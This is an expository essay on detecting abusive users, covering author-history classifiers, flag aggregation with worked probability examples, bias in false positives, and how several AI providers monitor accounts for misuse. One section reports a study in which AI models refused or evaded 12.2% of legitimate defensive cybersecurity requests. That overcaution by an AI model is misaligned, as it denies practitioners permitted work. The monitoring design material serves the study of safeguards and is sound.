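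Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting the messages at random, training on one part and testing on the other. With this dataset, a random split puts hundreds of tweets by the same two people in both parts, so a model can score well by learning their favourite topics and turns of phrase. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that only recognised these two users, labelling everything from one racist and everything from the other sexist, would reach an F1 score of 87%.

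To measure the effect on real models, they split the data by user, so that nobody's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. One leading model's macro-F1 had already dropped from 93% to 73% when they corrected a separate error that let test data into training. Splitting by user lowered it further to 44%, and the model found only 15% of the hateful tweets.

That fall is partly due to lopsided data, since removing one person from the training set can remove nearly all the examples of racism. Arango and colleagues therefore built a more balanced set, with at most 250 tweets per user in each category and extra hateful tweets from another collection. The same model then reached 78% on users it had not been trained on. When they trained it on the balanced set and tested it on a third collection, its F1 on hateful tweets was 53%, compared with 21% after training on the original data,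 which had twice as many tweets.

Leakage of this kind, where information about the test data gets into training, also explains much of the apparent value of author information. In the study of follower networks, a classifier that used only the author's position in the network scored 70.9% on sexist tweets, almost as high as the 72.1% for one that used the text. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to close ties among the 527 users who wrote sexist tweets. That may be partly right, but each connected user also has a separate vector, which can identify them to the classifier. The paper reports no results with training and test data split by user, so we can't separate the two explanations.

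The labels have a related problem. Under Waseem and Hovy's guidelines, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic could count as hateful if it contained an offensive screen name. According to Klubička and Fernández, the racist tweets' main author had an anti-Islam name. Some tweets were therefore labelled hateful partly because of who wrote them, which would help a classifier with author information do better.

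### Familiar and unfamiliar authors

Chaudhry and Lease tested their 20-tweet profiles with both kinds of split, which makes their paper the best available check on the Twitter results. They used what was left of the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a second set by Davidson and colleagues, and the balanced set that Arango and colleagues built from the two. Only six racist tweets from the first set were still online, so they tested it on sexism alone. The table gives F1 scores:

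| Tweets to detect | Random split, text alone | Random split, with 20 tweets | Split by user, text alone | Split by user, with 20 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist, Waseem and Hovy | 70.7 | 81.9 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Hateful, Davidson and colleagues | 33.6 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Hateful, balanced set | 76.4 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 69.8 |

On the sexist tweets, about three-quarters of the gain disappears when the model is tested on authors it wasn't trained on. This is probably because the 20 tweets were each author's latest at the time of download, so every tweet by the same person came with practically the same profile. With a random split, the model could use that profile to recognise people whose labelled tweets were in its training data. Splitting by user prevented this, so the model could use the profile only to infer what kind of person wrote the tweet.

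Even the remaining gain of 3 points is uncertain. Some of the 20 tweets may be newer than the tweet being tested, which would give the model information that a live system would not have. The paper also gives no margins of error, and the changes on the three datasets (gains of 3 and 1.3 points and a loss of 0.7) could partly be noise.

A shortage of past tweets explains little of the poor result on the Davidson set. Chaudhry and Lease point out that about 28% of its tweets came from authors with five or fewer past tweets available. But under the random split, macro-F1 rose by only 0.2 points even for authors with 16 to 20 tweets available.

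The two researchers agree that random splits are a poor test, but they argue that this is no reason to stop using authors' histories. They say people should not confuse "desirable user modeling with questionable experimental design". With a random split, what a model learns about an author depends on how many of that person's tweets happen to land in the training set. A profile of past tweets provides this information by design, and social media companies have the data to build one for any established user.

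They are right that the two are different, and a company has no reason to ignore what it knows about an account. But the correct test depends on what the company knows:

| Situation | Closest test | Gain from history |
|---|---|---|
| The account is familiar, and the company has labelled its past messages and used them in training | Later comments by known users (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 1.5 points of AUC, with newcomers included |
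| The account has past messages, but the company has never labelled them | Split by user (Chaudhry and Lease) | −0.7 to 3 points of F1 |
| The account is new | Text alone | None |

A random split overstates performance even for familiar accounts, because the training data can include messages an account wrote after the ones being tested. Splitting by date, as the Greek study did, avoids this. An AI provider that keeps reviewing and labelling an account's requests is in the first situation. It is in the second with a customer who signed up after the classifier's last training run, and in the third with a customer's first request.

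When the data was split by user, so that the text classifier was tested on authors absent from its training data, its F1 on sexist tweets dropped by 33 points, 11 times the gain from adding author history. A provider that tests its classifier on messages from known offenders could therefore badly overestimate how well it will detect new ones. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), a study of hate speech detection, likewise warns that random splits often overestimate real-world performance.

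The 2024 results don't change this picture much. Kapil and Ekbal gained 1.1 points on the Waseem and Hovy data, far less than the earlier papers reported. Their text-only model was much stronger, which left less room for improvement. Also, by then only 994 of the roughly 3,000 sexist tweets were available with author data. They don't report a split by user either, so even these small gains may include some leakage.

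Kapil and Ekbal also used an automatic classifier to count hateful posts in samples of 50 past tweets per user. In one dataset, users who posted hateful tweets averaged 7, compared with 2.5 for users who posted neutral ones. This difference is why history helps at all. But on average, 43 of the hateful users' 50 past tweets were not hateful, so a rule that flagged everything they write would be wrong most of the time. Kapil and Ekbal could retrieve only 18,000 of the dataset's 100,000 tweets, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts or the tweets were gone, so the worst offenders are probably missing from this count.

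All the models in these tests are old. A current language model could process an author's past messages in sequence and detect a threat that continues across them, which an average of word vectors would obscure. It would also interpret a single message better, leaving less room for history to improve detection. It is an open question which effect is larger, and the way to answer it would be to test a current model on data split by user and by date.

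### Bad moods and bad company

If abuse comes mainly from people with a lasting tendency toward it, their history should predict it better than their circumstances do. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested this with an experiment and CNN.com comment data. They define trolling broadly, to include personal attacks, swearing and deliberately provocative or off-topic posts.

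In the experiment, 667 people recruited online took a short quiz and then joined a discussion of a political article. Half got an easy quiz. The other half got a very hard one and were then told they had done worse than average. On a mood questionnaire, people who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier and more tense. Within each half, some participants saw three harmless comments under the article and others saw three troll comments. Two raters who did not know which group each participant was in then judged the participants' own comments.

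After the easy quiz and harmless comments, 35% of posts were trolling. With either a hard quiz or bad comments, the share was 47% to 49%, and with both it was 68%. Because the groups differed only in the quiz and comments they were given, this is strong evidence that circumstances can cause trolling. The 35% figure is high because the definition of trolling is broad, and many of these posts would not have broken a typical platform's rules. Participants also had to post something to get paid, whereas an annoyed reader of a real news site can leave.

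The CNN.com data cover 16.5 million posts from December 2012 to August 2013, of which other readers flagged 3.5%. Users with no earlier flags wrote 26% of the flagged posts. Users who had been flagged before wrote the other 74%, but it was easy to get flagged. Among users with at least ten posts and at least one flag, 40% had a lower flag rate than the site's average.

Cheng and colleagues then built a model to predict whether a post would be flagged, using about 116,000 posts, half of them flagged. They compared different kinds of information:

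| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
| Topic of the article | 0.58 |
| Recent history: whether the user's last post elsewhere was flagged, and how long ago it was | 0.60 |
| Overall history: number and share of the user's posts flagged so far | 0.66 |
| The user's identity | 0.66 |
| Previous five posts in the discussion | 0.74 |
| Previous posts and recent history | 0.77 |
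| Everything | 0.78 |

A person's overall record was informative by itself, with an AUC of 0.66, close to the 0.69 for past rejection rates on the Greek site. But once the model had the discussion and the user's recent history, all the other features combined raised the AUC by only 0.01, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the user features brought no improvement. The identity feature tests the idea of a fixed "bad user" most directly, because it lets the model learn a separate tendency for each of 45,895 people.

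History may be more useful than it appears in this study, for three reasons. Most importantly, the researchers wanted to study the general population, so they removed all banned users, about 20,000 people whose records would have been the most informative. Second, the discussion features included whether the user had written any of the previous five posts, so they partly reflect the user's own behaviour. This matters less, since the AUC was still 0.75 for users who were new to a discussion. Third, the model predicts flags, and readers may be quicker to flag a post in the middle of a quarrel.

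For people with no earlier flags or deleted posts, the full model scored 0.70, but without the discussion features it dropped to below 0.56, close to guessing. This is a serious limit on a site like Wikipedia, where many attackers are newcomers.

Later studies confirm that the conversation matters. Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, studied more than a million Reddit responses and found that toxic comments made further toxic comments more likely, and that the immediately preceding comments had more influence than the original post. *Context Matters* (2025) also argues for judging a reply together with the message it answers. Yang and Grenon-Godbout (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, built a detector for the games company Ubisoft that uses the preceding chat. It flagged 82% of the players whom others had reported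 for their chat, with 90% precision.

### Recent behaviour and lasting reputations

An author's latest actions seem to be the most useful part of their history. Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of CNN.com users who had joined the same discussion, posted equally often and never been flagged before. One user in each pair then had a post flagged in that discussion. In their next discussion, 4.6% of the flagged users had a post flagged, compared with 2.1% of the others. The risk of another flag was highest within five minutes of the first flagged post and then fell gradually. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a bad mood wearing off, though they note that people with more self-control may also wait longer before posting again.

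One recent flag therefore doubled the risk of another, but more than 95% of recently flagged users' next posts drew no flag. A recent flag is a good reason to look more closely at an account for a while, but not to punish it in advance.

The best evidence for lasting differences between people comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who tried to detect hateful users rather than hateful messages. Crowd workers labeled 544 of 4,972 Twitter users hateful, based on their profiles. A model that used the retweet network then separated the two groups with an AUC of 95%, compared with 88% for models without it. But the workers judged whether an account endorsed hateful ideas, such as Holocaust denial. Beliefs of that kind last for years and bring people together, while anger over a news story may pass within hours. History should therefore be more useful for detecting abuse that comes from a conviction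 or a continuing plan than abuse caused by a mood.

An author's recent behaviour improves detection somewhat, mostly for accounts the platform already knows and for messages that are ambiguous by themselves. The research gives much less support to permanent labels for "bad users", because the largest gains from author information came from recognising a handful of individuals. Chaudhry and Lease suggest giving old tweets less weight or using only recent ones, partly so that past behaviour doesn't keep counting against people who have changed.

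## A worked example of adding up flags

The studies of author history measure how well a classifier labels a person's next message. An AI company also has to decide which accounts to restrict, and for that decision even a plain count of flags can be far more reliable than a single flag. The invented example below uses round numbers to show how large the benefit can be and which assumptions it depends on.

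One million accounts send 200 messages each. A thousand of these accounts are abusive, and each sends 10 violating messages and 190 harmless ones. The classifier has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Flagging messages individually works poorly. The 200 million messages include 10,000 violations, or one in 20,000. The classifier flags 6,000 of these violations and about 200,000 harmless messages, so only 2.9% of its flags are correct.

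Security engineers call it the base-rate fallacy when someone judges a detector by its false-positive rate alone. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recalls that data-mining tools for spotting network intrusions proved unworkable around 2000 because none could get its false-positive rate below one in a thousand, the rate assumed here. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and attributes them to the base rate. The paper recommends accepting the extra alerts and having analysts sort them, because stricter settings would miss real attacks.

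### From flagged messages to flagged accounts

An innocent account's 200 messages each have a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, so the account gets λ = 0.2 flags on average. When there are many messages and each has a small chance of a flag, the total closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k flags is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. With λ = 0.2, the chance is 0.8187308 for no flags, 0.1637462 for one, 0.0163746 for two and 0.0010916 for three. It follows that:

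- P(three or more) = 1 − 0.8187308 − 0.1637462 − 0.0163746 = 0.0011484, or 1,147 of the 999,000 innocent accounts.
- P(four or more) = 0.0011484 − 0.0010916 = 0.0000568, or 57 accounts.

Each abusive account has ten violating messages, each with a 60% chance of being flagged. The number of correct flags follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k is C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of ten. The chance of fewer than three correct flags is 1.2%, and the chance of exactly three is 4.2%. Correct flags alone would therefore bring 988 of the 1,000 abusive accounts to at least three flags and 945 to at least four. Wrong flags on each account's 190 harmless messages raise those totals to 990 and 953.

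| Company acts at | Abusive accounts caught | Innocent accounts caught | Share of actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 1,000 | 181,088 | 0.5% |
| 2 flags | 999 | 17,506 | 5% |
| 3 flags | 990 | 1,147 | 46% |
| 4 flags | 953 | 57 | 94% |
| 5 flags | 854 | 2 | More than 99% |

Each extra flag the company requires before acting on an account cuts the number of innocent accounts it catches by a factor of 10 to 25. Few abusers escape as a result, as long as the threshold stays well below six, the average number of correct flags per abuser. With a threshold of four, 94% of the accounts caught belong to abusers, even though 97% of the classifier's flags are wrong. The company also catches 95% of all abusers, despite the classifier missing 40% of their violations.

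The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. With the 0.34% that Wulczyn and colleagues measured on Wikipedia, a limit of four flags would catch about 5,200 innocent accounts instead of 57. A company with so little abuse would set a stricter threshold for flagging messages than Wulczyn and colleagues did, but would then miss more violations.

### When the errors fall on the same people

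The Poisson formula assumes that wrong flags fall at random, so an account with one wrong flag is no more likely than any other to get a second. Apple's 2021 plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among customers' iCloud photos shows why this assumption can matter. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple intended to start a human review at 30 matches, and promised a threshold high enough to keep wrong alarms to one in a trillion accounts. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that outsiders knew almost nothing about the 100.5 million photos in Apple's tests, and that a general matching algorithm may not treat all kinds of images alike. If the algorithm tends to wrongly match one kind of picture, a person with many pictures of that kind could reach 30 matches.

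Now suppose that 1% of the innocent accounts in the example belong to security researchers, biologists and crime novelists, and that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their messages. These 9,990 accounts get four flags each on average, which is already the limit. The chance that any one of them gets four or more is 1 − e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 8 + 10.67), or 57%.

| | Same error rate for everyone | 2% error rate for 1% of innocent accounts |
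|---|---|---|
| Average false-positive rate | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Share of message flags that are right | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Abusive accounts caught at four flags | 953 | 953 |
| Innocent accounts caught at four flags | 57 | 5,716 |
| Share of account actions that are right | 94% | 14% |

An engineer who checked the classifier on a random sample of messages would hardly notice the difference. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem either. At eight flags, the company would still catch 511 innocent accounts and only 209 of the abusers.

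Counting flags also magnifies differences in error rates between groups. If the classifier wrongly flags one group's messages twice as often as other people's, members of that group are about 14 times as likely to reach four wrong flags. Messages from the researchers and novelists in the example are 20 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, which makes these users about 10,000 times as likely to reach four wrong flags.

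### Dialects, communities and professions

A twofold difference is realistic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets. The classifiers from all five sets labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

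Two further results suggest that much of the gap in flag rates is error, which the gap alone could not show. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to disregard signs of dialect, which substantially reduced false positives on African American English and hardly affected the detection of hate speech.

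Similar errors affect gay and transgender people. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, describe "mock impoliteness", the joking insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. Software that looks only at the words scores these as real insults. In their study, a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Adding up the messages didn't correct the error, because it recurred throughout the account. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a related finding by a researcher named Dorn that the smaller a gender group's share of the data, the higher its tweets' toxicity scores.

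Errors can be heavily concentrated in one person's messages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test of four hate speech detectors on slurs used in a friendly or proud way by members of the group they target. The detectors judged only about 18% to 40% of these uses correctly, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. At those rates, a group member who used a slur six times in a friendly way would probably have four flags.

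A group can have a low rate of wrong flags and still be treated unfairly. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and asked how well each separated harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. A system that handles a language poorly may flag few messages in it, which looks lenient but leaves speakers of that language exposed to abuse.

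These studies concern offensive language, while misuse classifiers at AI companies look for requests about such things as hacking or dangerous biology. For them, a person's work is likely to matter more than their dialect. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The rate varied greatly by task:

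| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The refusals also clustered by meaning. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten requests most similar to each request. When the models had refused a request, they had also refused 32.7% of its neighbours, compared with 12.3% when they had answered it. A malware analyst asks similar questions all day and so keeps running into the same error. If a company counted each refusal as a flag, the analyst would reach four flags after only about a dozen requests.

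The three models in the study date from 2024, and a refusal by a model is not the same as a flag from a separate classifier, but Anthropic's figures for a newer system show the same unevenness. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that pass risky requests to a less capable model. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but on most requests about biology and chemistry. Users who asked mainly about those subjects therefore triggered the classifiers routinely, despite the low average.

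The 5% is the share of all sessions that triggered a classifier, rightly or wrongly, so it is not comparable with the 0.1% in the example. A security practitioner quoted by the trade news site SecurityBrief mistakenly called it a false-positive rate and reported that legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards significantly more often. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately made the biology safeguards broad because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A retrained classifier later cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions and school-level biology. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it. That makes sense as a way to withhold risky answers, but a company that added up these events for each account would mainly flag biologists.

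Wrong flags can also lead to more wrong flags. If the Greek moderators had rejected an author's earlier comments because they misread the author's dialect, a model trained on their decisions would repeat the mistake on that author's next comment. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, warn that models given traits such as gender or race may learn to always label one group's comments abusive. A biased record can have a similar effect even if it doesn't include the trait.

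### Large customers and single requests

A fixed limit on flags works only if accounts send similar numbers of messages. An innocent account that sends 2,000 messages instead of 200 gets two wrong flags on average and has a 14% chance of reaching four, about 2,500 times the chance for an account that sends 200.

For a business customer with a million messages, the flag count can't reveal one end user who sends ten violating messages. The classifier correctly flags about six of those ten, but it also produces about 1,000 wrong flags across the account. The number of wrong flags typically varies by chance by about 32 in either direction, the square root of 1,000, so nobody could notice six more.

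If the customer labels its end users, the provider can count flags for each user instead. Suppose there are 5,000 users with 200 messages each. The abuser then has about six flags, while the others average 0.2. The chance that at least one innocent user reaches four flags is about one in four. This again assumes that the classifier has the same error rate for every user.

Counting flags also misses the person who needs only one answer. In the example, an account with a single violating message has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching four flags, and at least three of those flags would have to be wrong. If someone spreads ten violations over ten accounts, one per account, each account has the same low chance of reaching four flags.

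OpenAI deals with this by blocking an end user from its models completely after a single violation if its confidence is high. This rule needs an extremely accurate classifier. Across the example's 200 million messages, even a false-positive rate of one in a million would block about 200 innocent users, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual end user. Withholding only the dangerous reply is a milder option that prevents the harm without judging the person. If the classifier is wrong, an innocent user loses one answer instead of all access.

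### Weighing flags instead of counting them

Counting flags gives every flag the same weight and ignores unflagged messages. A more general method starts with the odds that an account is abusive before anyone looks at its messages. In the example, those odds are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. Each message then raises or lowers the odds.

In an abusive account, 5% of the messages are violations, so the chance that any given message draws a flag is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 3.1%. In an innocent account it is 0.1%. A flag is therefore about 31 times as likely in an abusive account and multiplies the odds by 31. A message without a flag multiplies them by 0.97. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

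log(odds of abuse) = log(prior odds) + sum over all messages of log(P(result | abusive) / P(result | innocent))

The last logarithm is called a log-likelihood ratio. "Result" means flag or no flag here, but it could be the classifier's exact score, or any other signal if the company knows how often it occurs in both kinds of account. With natural logarithms, the prior is −6.907, each flag adds 3.432 and each message without one subtracts 0.030. An account with four flags and 196 other messages comes to −6.907 + 13.730 − 5.966 = 0.857, which is odds of 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 70%. With three flags the probability is 7%, and with five it is 99%. The 94% in the earlier table is higher because it covers accounts with four or more flags.

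The method can also take account of a person's work. The security researchers in the example have a false-positive rate of 2%, so each flag multiplies the odds of abuse by only 2.45. For a researcher with four flags in 200 messages, the probability of abuse falls from one in 1,000 at the start to about one in 10,000, because an abusive researcher would have had about ten flags. This protects innocent researchers, but most abusers in this group would escape, because abuse becomes more likely than not only after 14 flags.

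They would also have a reason to pose as researchers, so a company can't take people at their word. Honest statements don't always help either. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When they removed those mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%. Verification works better for professions than for dialects. OpenAI offers approved security professionals special access to its models, partly because its monitors may affect their legitimate work.

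If a company doesn't know which accounts belong to such a group, it can discount the evidence. A rule of thumb from survey statistics treats n signals with an average correlation of ρ as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent signals. Four flags count as four if ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1, because the last three repeat the information in the first. In the mixed population above, only about 5% of accounts with exactly four flags are abusive. The formula gives that figure if ρ is 0.13, which makes four flags count as about 2.9. The company has to estimate ρ from accounts that people have reviewed, and a single compromise value still overstates the case against researchers and understates the case against everyone else.

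### What a company can change

Flag rates are fairer to heavy users than counts, but a few violations can still go unnoticed in a large account. If an account had 2,000 messages instead of 200, the limit would have to rise from four flags to ten to keep the risk for an innocent user about the same. The chance of catching an abuser with ten violations would then fall from 95% to 23%.

Letting old flags lose weight prevents chance errors from piling up over years of normal use. OpenAI has a mild version of this. When an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky in cybersecurity or biology, this can trigger extra automated checks on all of its requests to certain models, whatever their subject. The checks stop after a while if the risky requests do, but new ones extend the checks, so a biologist who asks similar questions every working day might rarely be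 free of them. Letting flags decay helps people who are occasionally flagged by chance much more than people whose requests the classifier persistently misclassifies.

The more severe the suspected abuse, the less evidence the company needs before acting. Severity shouldn't automatically make a flag count as stronger evidence, because a flag for a suspected weapons request may be no more reliable than a flag for an insult. If C is the harm from acting against an innocent account and H is the harm from leaving an abusive one alone, acting is worthwhile once the probability of abuse exceeds C / (C + H). When C and H are equal, that threshold is 50%. When H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%, and most of the accounts the company acts against may be innocent. It is therefore important to keep C low, for example by slowing an account down or checking its replies before taking away access.

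Human review can correct many of these errors, and counting flags by account makes it practical. In the mixed population, reviewers would have about 6,700 accounts to examine instead of 244,000 flagged messages. If they recognised 90% of the abusers among those accounts and mistook 5% of the innocent users for abusers, they would act against 858 abusers and 286 innocent users. Abusers would then make up 75% of the accounts acted against, compared with 14% without review.

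The improvement depends on reviewers not making the same mistakes as the classifier. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that Apple's photo plan included a second, independent matching algorithm, which would run before any person saw an image. A picture that fooled one algorithm would probably not fool the other. Human reviewers are not automatically independent of the classifier. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and classifiers learn from annotators' labels. Similarly, a reviewer who knows nothing about malware analysis may see four alarming requests where a malware analyst would see routine work.

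## How AI providers add up signals from an account

The company in the worked example had one classifier and one limit. Real providers have several classifiers, and the largest providers judge both messages and accounts. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each describe classifiers that check for harmful content and a further process that checks for repeated violations by the same customer. They differ in whose record they keep, which signals go into it, and what they do when the record looks bad.

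### Microsoft: from a flag to a suspension

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its cloud service, Azure. A content filter checks each prompt and reply as it passes through. Microsoft also runs a separate system to detect "content and behaviors" that may break its terms. Microsoft divides this abuse monitoring into four steps:

1. **Content classification.** Classifiers look for harmful text and images in prompts and replies, and give each finding a category and a severity level.
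2. **Abuse pattern capture.** Algorithms look at how a customer uses the service over time and score the signs of abuse. The score depends on how often the classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, whether the behaviour seems intentional, and whether it is getting worse.
3. **Review and decision.** Another AI model may check a sample of the flagged prompts and replies. If it isn't confident enough, or isn't available, an authorised employee may look at them.
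4. **Notification and action.** If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Customers who don't fix it, or whose abuse is severe or recurring, can lose access.

Microsoft gives two examples of behaviour likely to score high in the second step: a large volume of severe content, and repeated jailbreak attempts, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A single jailbreak prompt may come from a curious person who found it on a forum, but curiosity is a poor explanation for a dozen different ones in a week. Detecting repeated attempts is a good use of account-level aggregation because a single message often doesn't reveal the user's intent.

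The emphasis on volume is more worrying, because raw counts penalise large customers. Microsoft doesn't say whether it corrects for a customer's size.

The third step relies less on people than Roblox's Sentinel, which leaves the decisions to trained analysts. This is cheaper and exposes fewer prompts to human readers. But a reviewing model may repeat the classifier's mistakes with high confidence, in which case no person reviews them.

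Warning a business customer before penalizing it makes sense, since the business may not know what one of its end users has been doing. The penalty can still affect people who had nothing to do with the abuse. Microsoft separates the data for human review by resource, Azure's term for a single installation of a service. But it also refers to severe or recurring abuse in a customer's subscription, which can contain many resources, and can slow down or suspend the whole subscription. A firm that runs two apps under one subscription could therefore lose both because of abuse in one.

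### Google and Anthropic: projects, users and customers

Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a policy page for the Gemini API, describes a simpler process. Automated systems scan for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Employees may assess anything these systems flag, and may review a whole project if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Google doesn't say how many flags, or over what period, count as consistent.

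Google lists four possible responses: an email asking about the customer's use case, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. Closure based on one project's record can extend beyond the Gemini API to other Google services. Google says it will include an appeal link when it contacts a customer about a suspension or closure.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated page probably from 2023, is even shorter. Anthropic tracked metrics on "users and customers" that broke its rules, and used thresholds, which it kept refining, to trigger automated actions and reviews. Staff decided difficult cases and regularly audited the classifiers. The phrase "users and customers" shows that Anthropic was already considering both the business that holds the account and the person who uses its app. Its API accepts an optional user_id with each request,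 much like OpenAI's safety identifier.

The page is old, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic started than of what it does now. Of the two newer Anthropic systems described earlier, one looks at the whole account and summarises all of a user's exchanges for human reviewers, while the other acts on a single risky request by passing it to a weaker model.

### OpenAI: the record changes how the model answers

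The most detailed description is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the Astra model in September. At the message level, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation has turned to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it has, a second model, which can reason about OpenAI's rules, works out what kind of help the reply would give and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity resembles patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

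When an account reaches a risk threshold in these monitors, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review, sometimes followed by a manual one. It looks for malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Its examples are repeated attempts to chain exploits, which means combining several security flaws into one attack, and repeated requests for practical help with dangerous biology. It may then:

- monitor the account more closely;
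- block more of its requests;
- invite the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals;
- restrict access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities;
- suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to accounts that it considers higher risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most "dual-use" cybersecurity requests (those that could help either an attacker or a defender), which it would normally answer, and the monitors look at more context. The effect is similar to that of the personal thresholds in the Greek moderation model. A wrongly suspected user loses much less than they would from a ban, but may find it harder to tell what has happened, because the only sign could be a less helpful model.

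OpenAI describes a separate procedure for organisations that use its GPT-5 model through the API. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. For a single labelled end user, the mildest response is to hold back the reply until extra checks are complete, instead of showing it word by word as the model writes it.

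A week is a reasonable time for an honest business to find an offender among its users. But if the provider relied on account penalties alone, someone seeking help with a weapon could keep trying during that week, which is far too long. Message-level blocks therefore have to stop such requests in the meantime.

The table compares the four companies:

| Company | Whose record it judges | What leads to closer review or action | What it doesn't disclose |
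|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customer, including its resources and subscription | Frequent, severe or apparently intentional abuse | Weight of each signal, time period, any correction for size |
| Google | Project | Consistently suspicious activity | Number of flags, time period, any use of end-user labels |
| Anthropic, about 2023 | Users and customers | Violation metrics above a threshold | Which metrics, which thresholds, what the automated actions were |
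| OpenAI | Account, organisation or labelled end user | High risk scores, escalation, repeated attempts | Exact thresholds, weight of each signal |

None of these documents gives the share of account decisions that are correct. In the worked example, that share was 94% if the classifier's errors fell at random and 14% if they fell on the same people. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, and it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

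The companies have a good reason to keep their thresholds secret, since an offender who knows the limit can stay just below it. That reason doesn't apply to error rates, such as the share of decisions that reviewers overturn. Customers and outside researchers could use these rates to learn whether the system works, and they would be of little use to an offender.

### From a single prompt to a background check

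In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues list possible inputs for deciding whether someone is misusing a model, ranging from a single prompt to the user's past interactions and background checks. Providers already use inputs from both ends of this range and some from the middle.

The conversation is a useful level between the message and the account. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal that the user may intend harm, but typically no single message does. It also tests the model with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Judging a whole conversation needs no permanent record of the user and can detect some patterns that a message-level classifier misses, but it doesn't help when someone spreads a plan over many short conversations.

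Unlike the other inputs, background checks come before any misuse, and OpenAI uses them mainly to allow more. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals wider access. In one OpenAI test, which asks for working demonstrations that an attacker could use a particular flaw (proof-of-concept exploits), Astra completes 2.4% of tasks under the normal rules and 92% with the programme's Daybreak Blue access. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one account and a full answer on another.

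In the method that weighs flags, a background check would change the prior odds of abuse. Providers shouldn't treat a good result as proof that an account is safe, because a verified person can change their plans or lose control of their account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among its threats and continues to monitor approved users. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue.

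### The case for judging each message

A message-level control can stop a dangerous reply before anyone reads it. An account record becomes informative only after several attempts, and by then the user may already have what they wanted. Even an accurate system that reviews an account, emails its owner and waits for an explanation can only limit further harm.

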